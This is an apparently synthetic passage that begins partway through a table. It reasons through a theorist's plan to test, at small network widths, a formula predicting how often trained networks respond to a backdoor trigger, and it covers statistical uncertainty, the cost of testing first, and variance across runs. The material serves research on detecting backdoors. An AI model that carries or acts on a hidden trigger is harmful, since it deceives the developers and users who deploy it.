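| 1,024 | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| 4,096 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 16,384 | 4.1% | 1.1% |

A test at width 1,024 would take little compute, but the two predictions are too close to tell apart there, so the theorist chooses 4,096. If separate training runs at the same width typically differ from their average by one percentage point, then with 16 runs at each of the two narrow widths and four at 4,096, the comparison has an uncertainty of about 0.7 points. The theorist decides beforehand to drop the project if the result is more than 1.5 points from 4.5%. A correct formula would fail this test about 4% of the time.

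Suppose the test takes two weeks, developing the full theory takes a year, and the theorist gives the formula a 30% chance of being right. If the test is accurate, testing first and continuing only after a success takes about four months on average. Using AI to write the proof might shorten the development time, but a proof about the wrong quantity would still be no use to the developer.

The theorist should also look at the individual runs. An average of 4.5% could mean that every network responds to the trigger 4.5% of the time, or that 4.5% of networks always respond. In the second case, the standard deviation across runs would be about 21 percentage points instead of one. This matters because the developer will deploy a single network, which might be one that always responds.

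Even a clear success would apply only to a fixed data set, so the theorist would have to repeat the comparison with a data set that grows with the width before anyone relied on the narrow tests. If the developer can test the finished model directly for this backdoor, that test would be better evidence than the formula.
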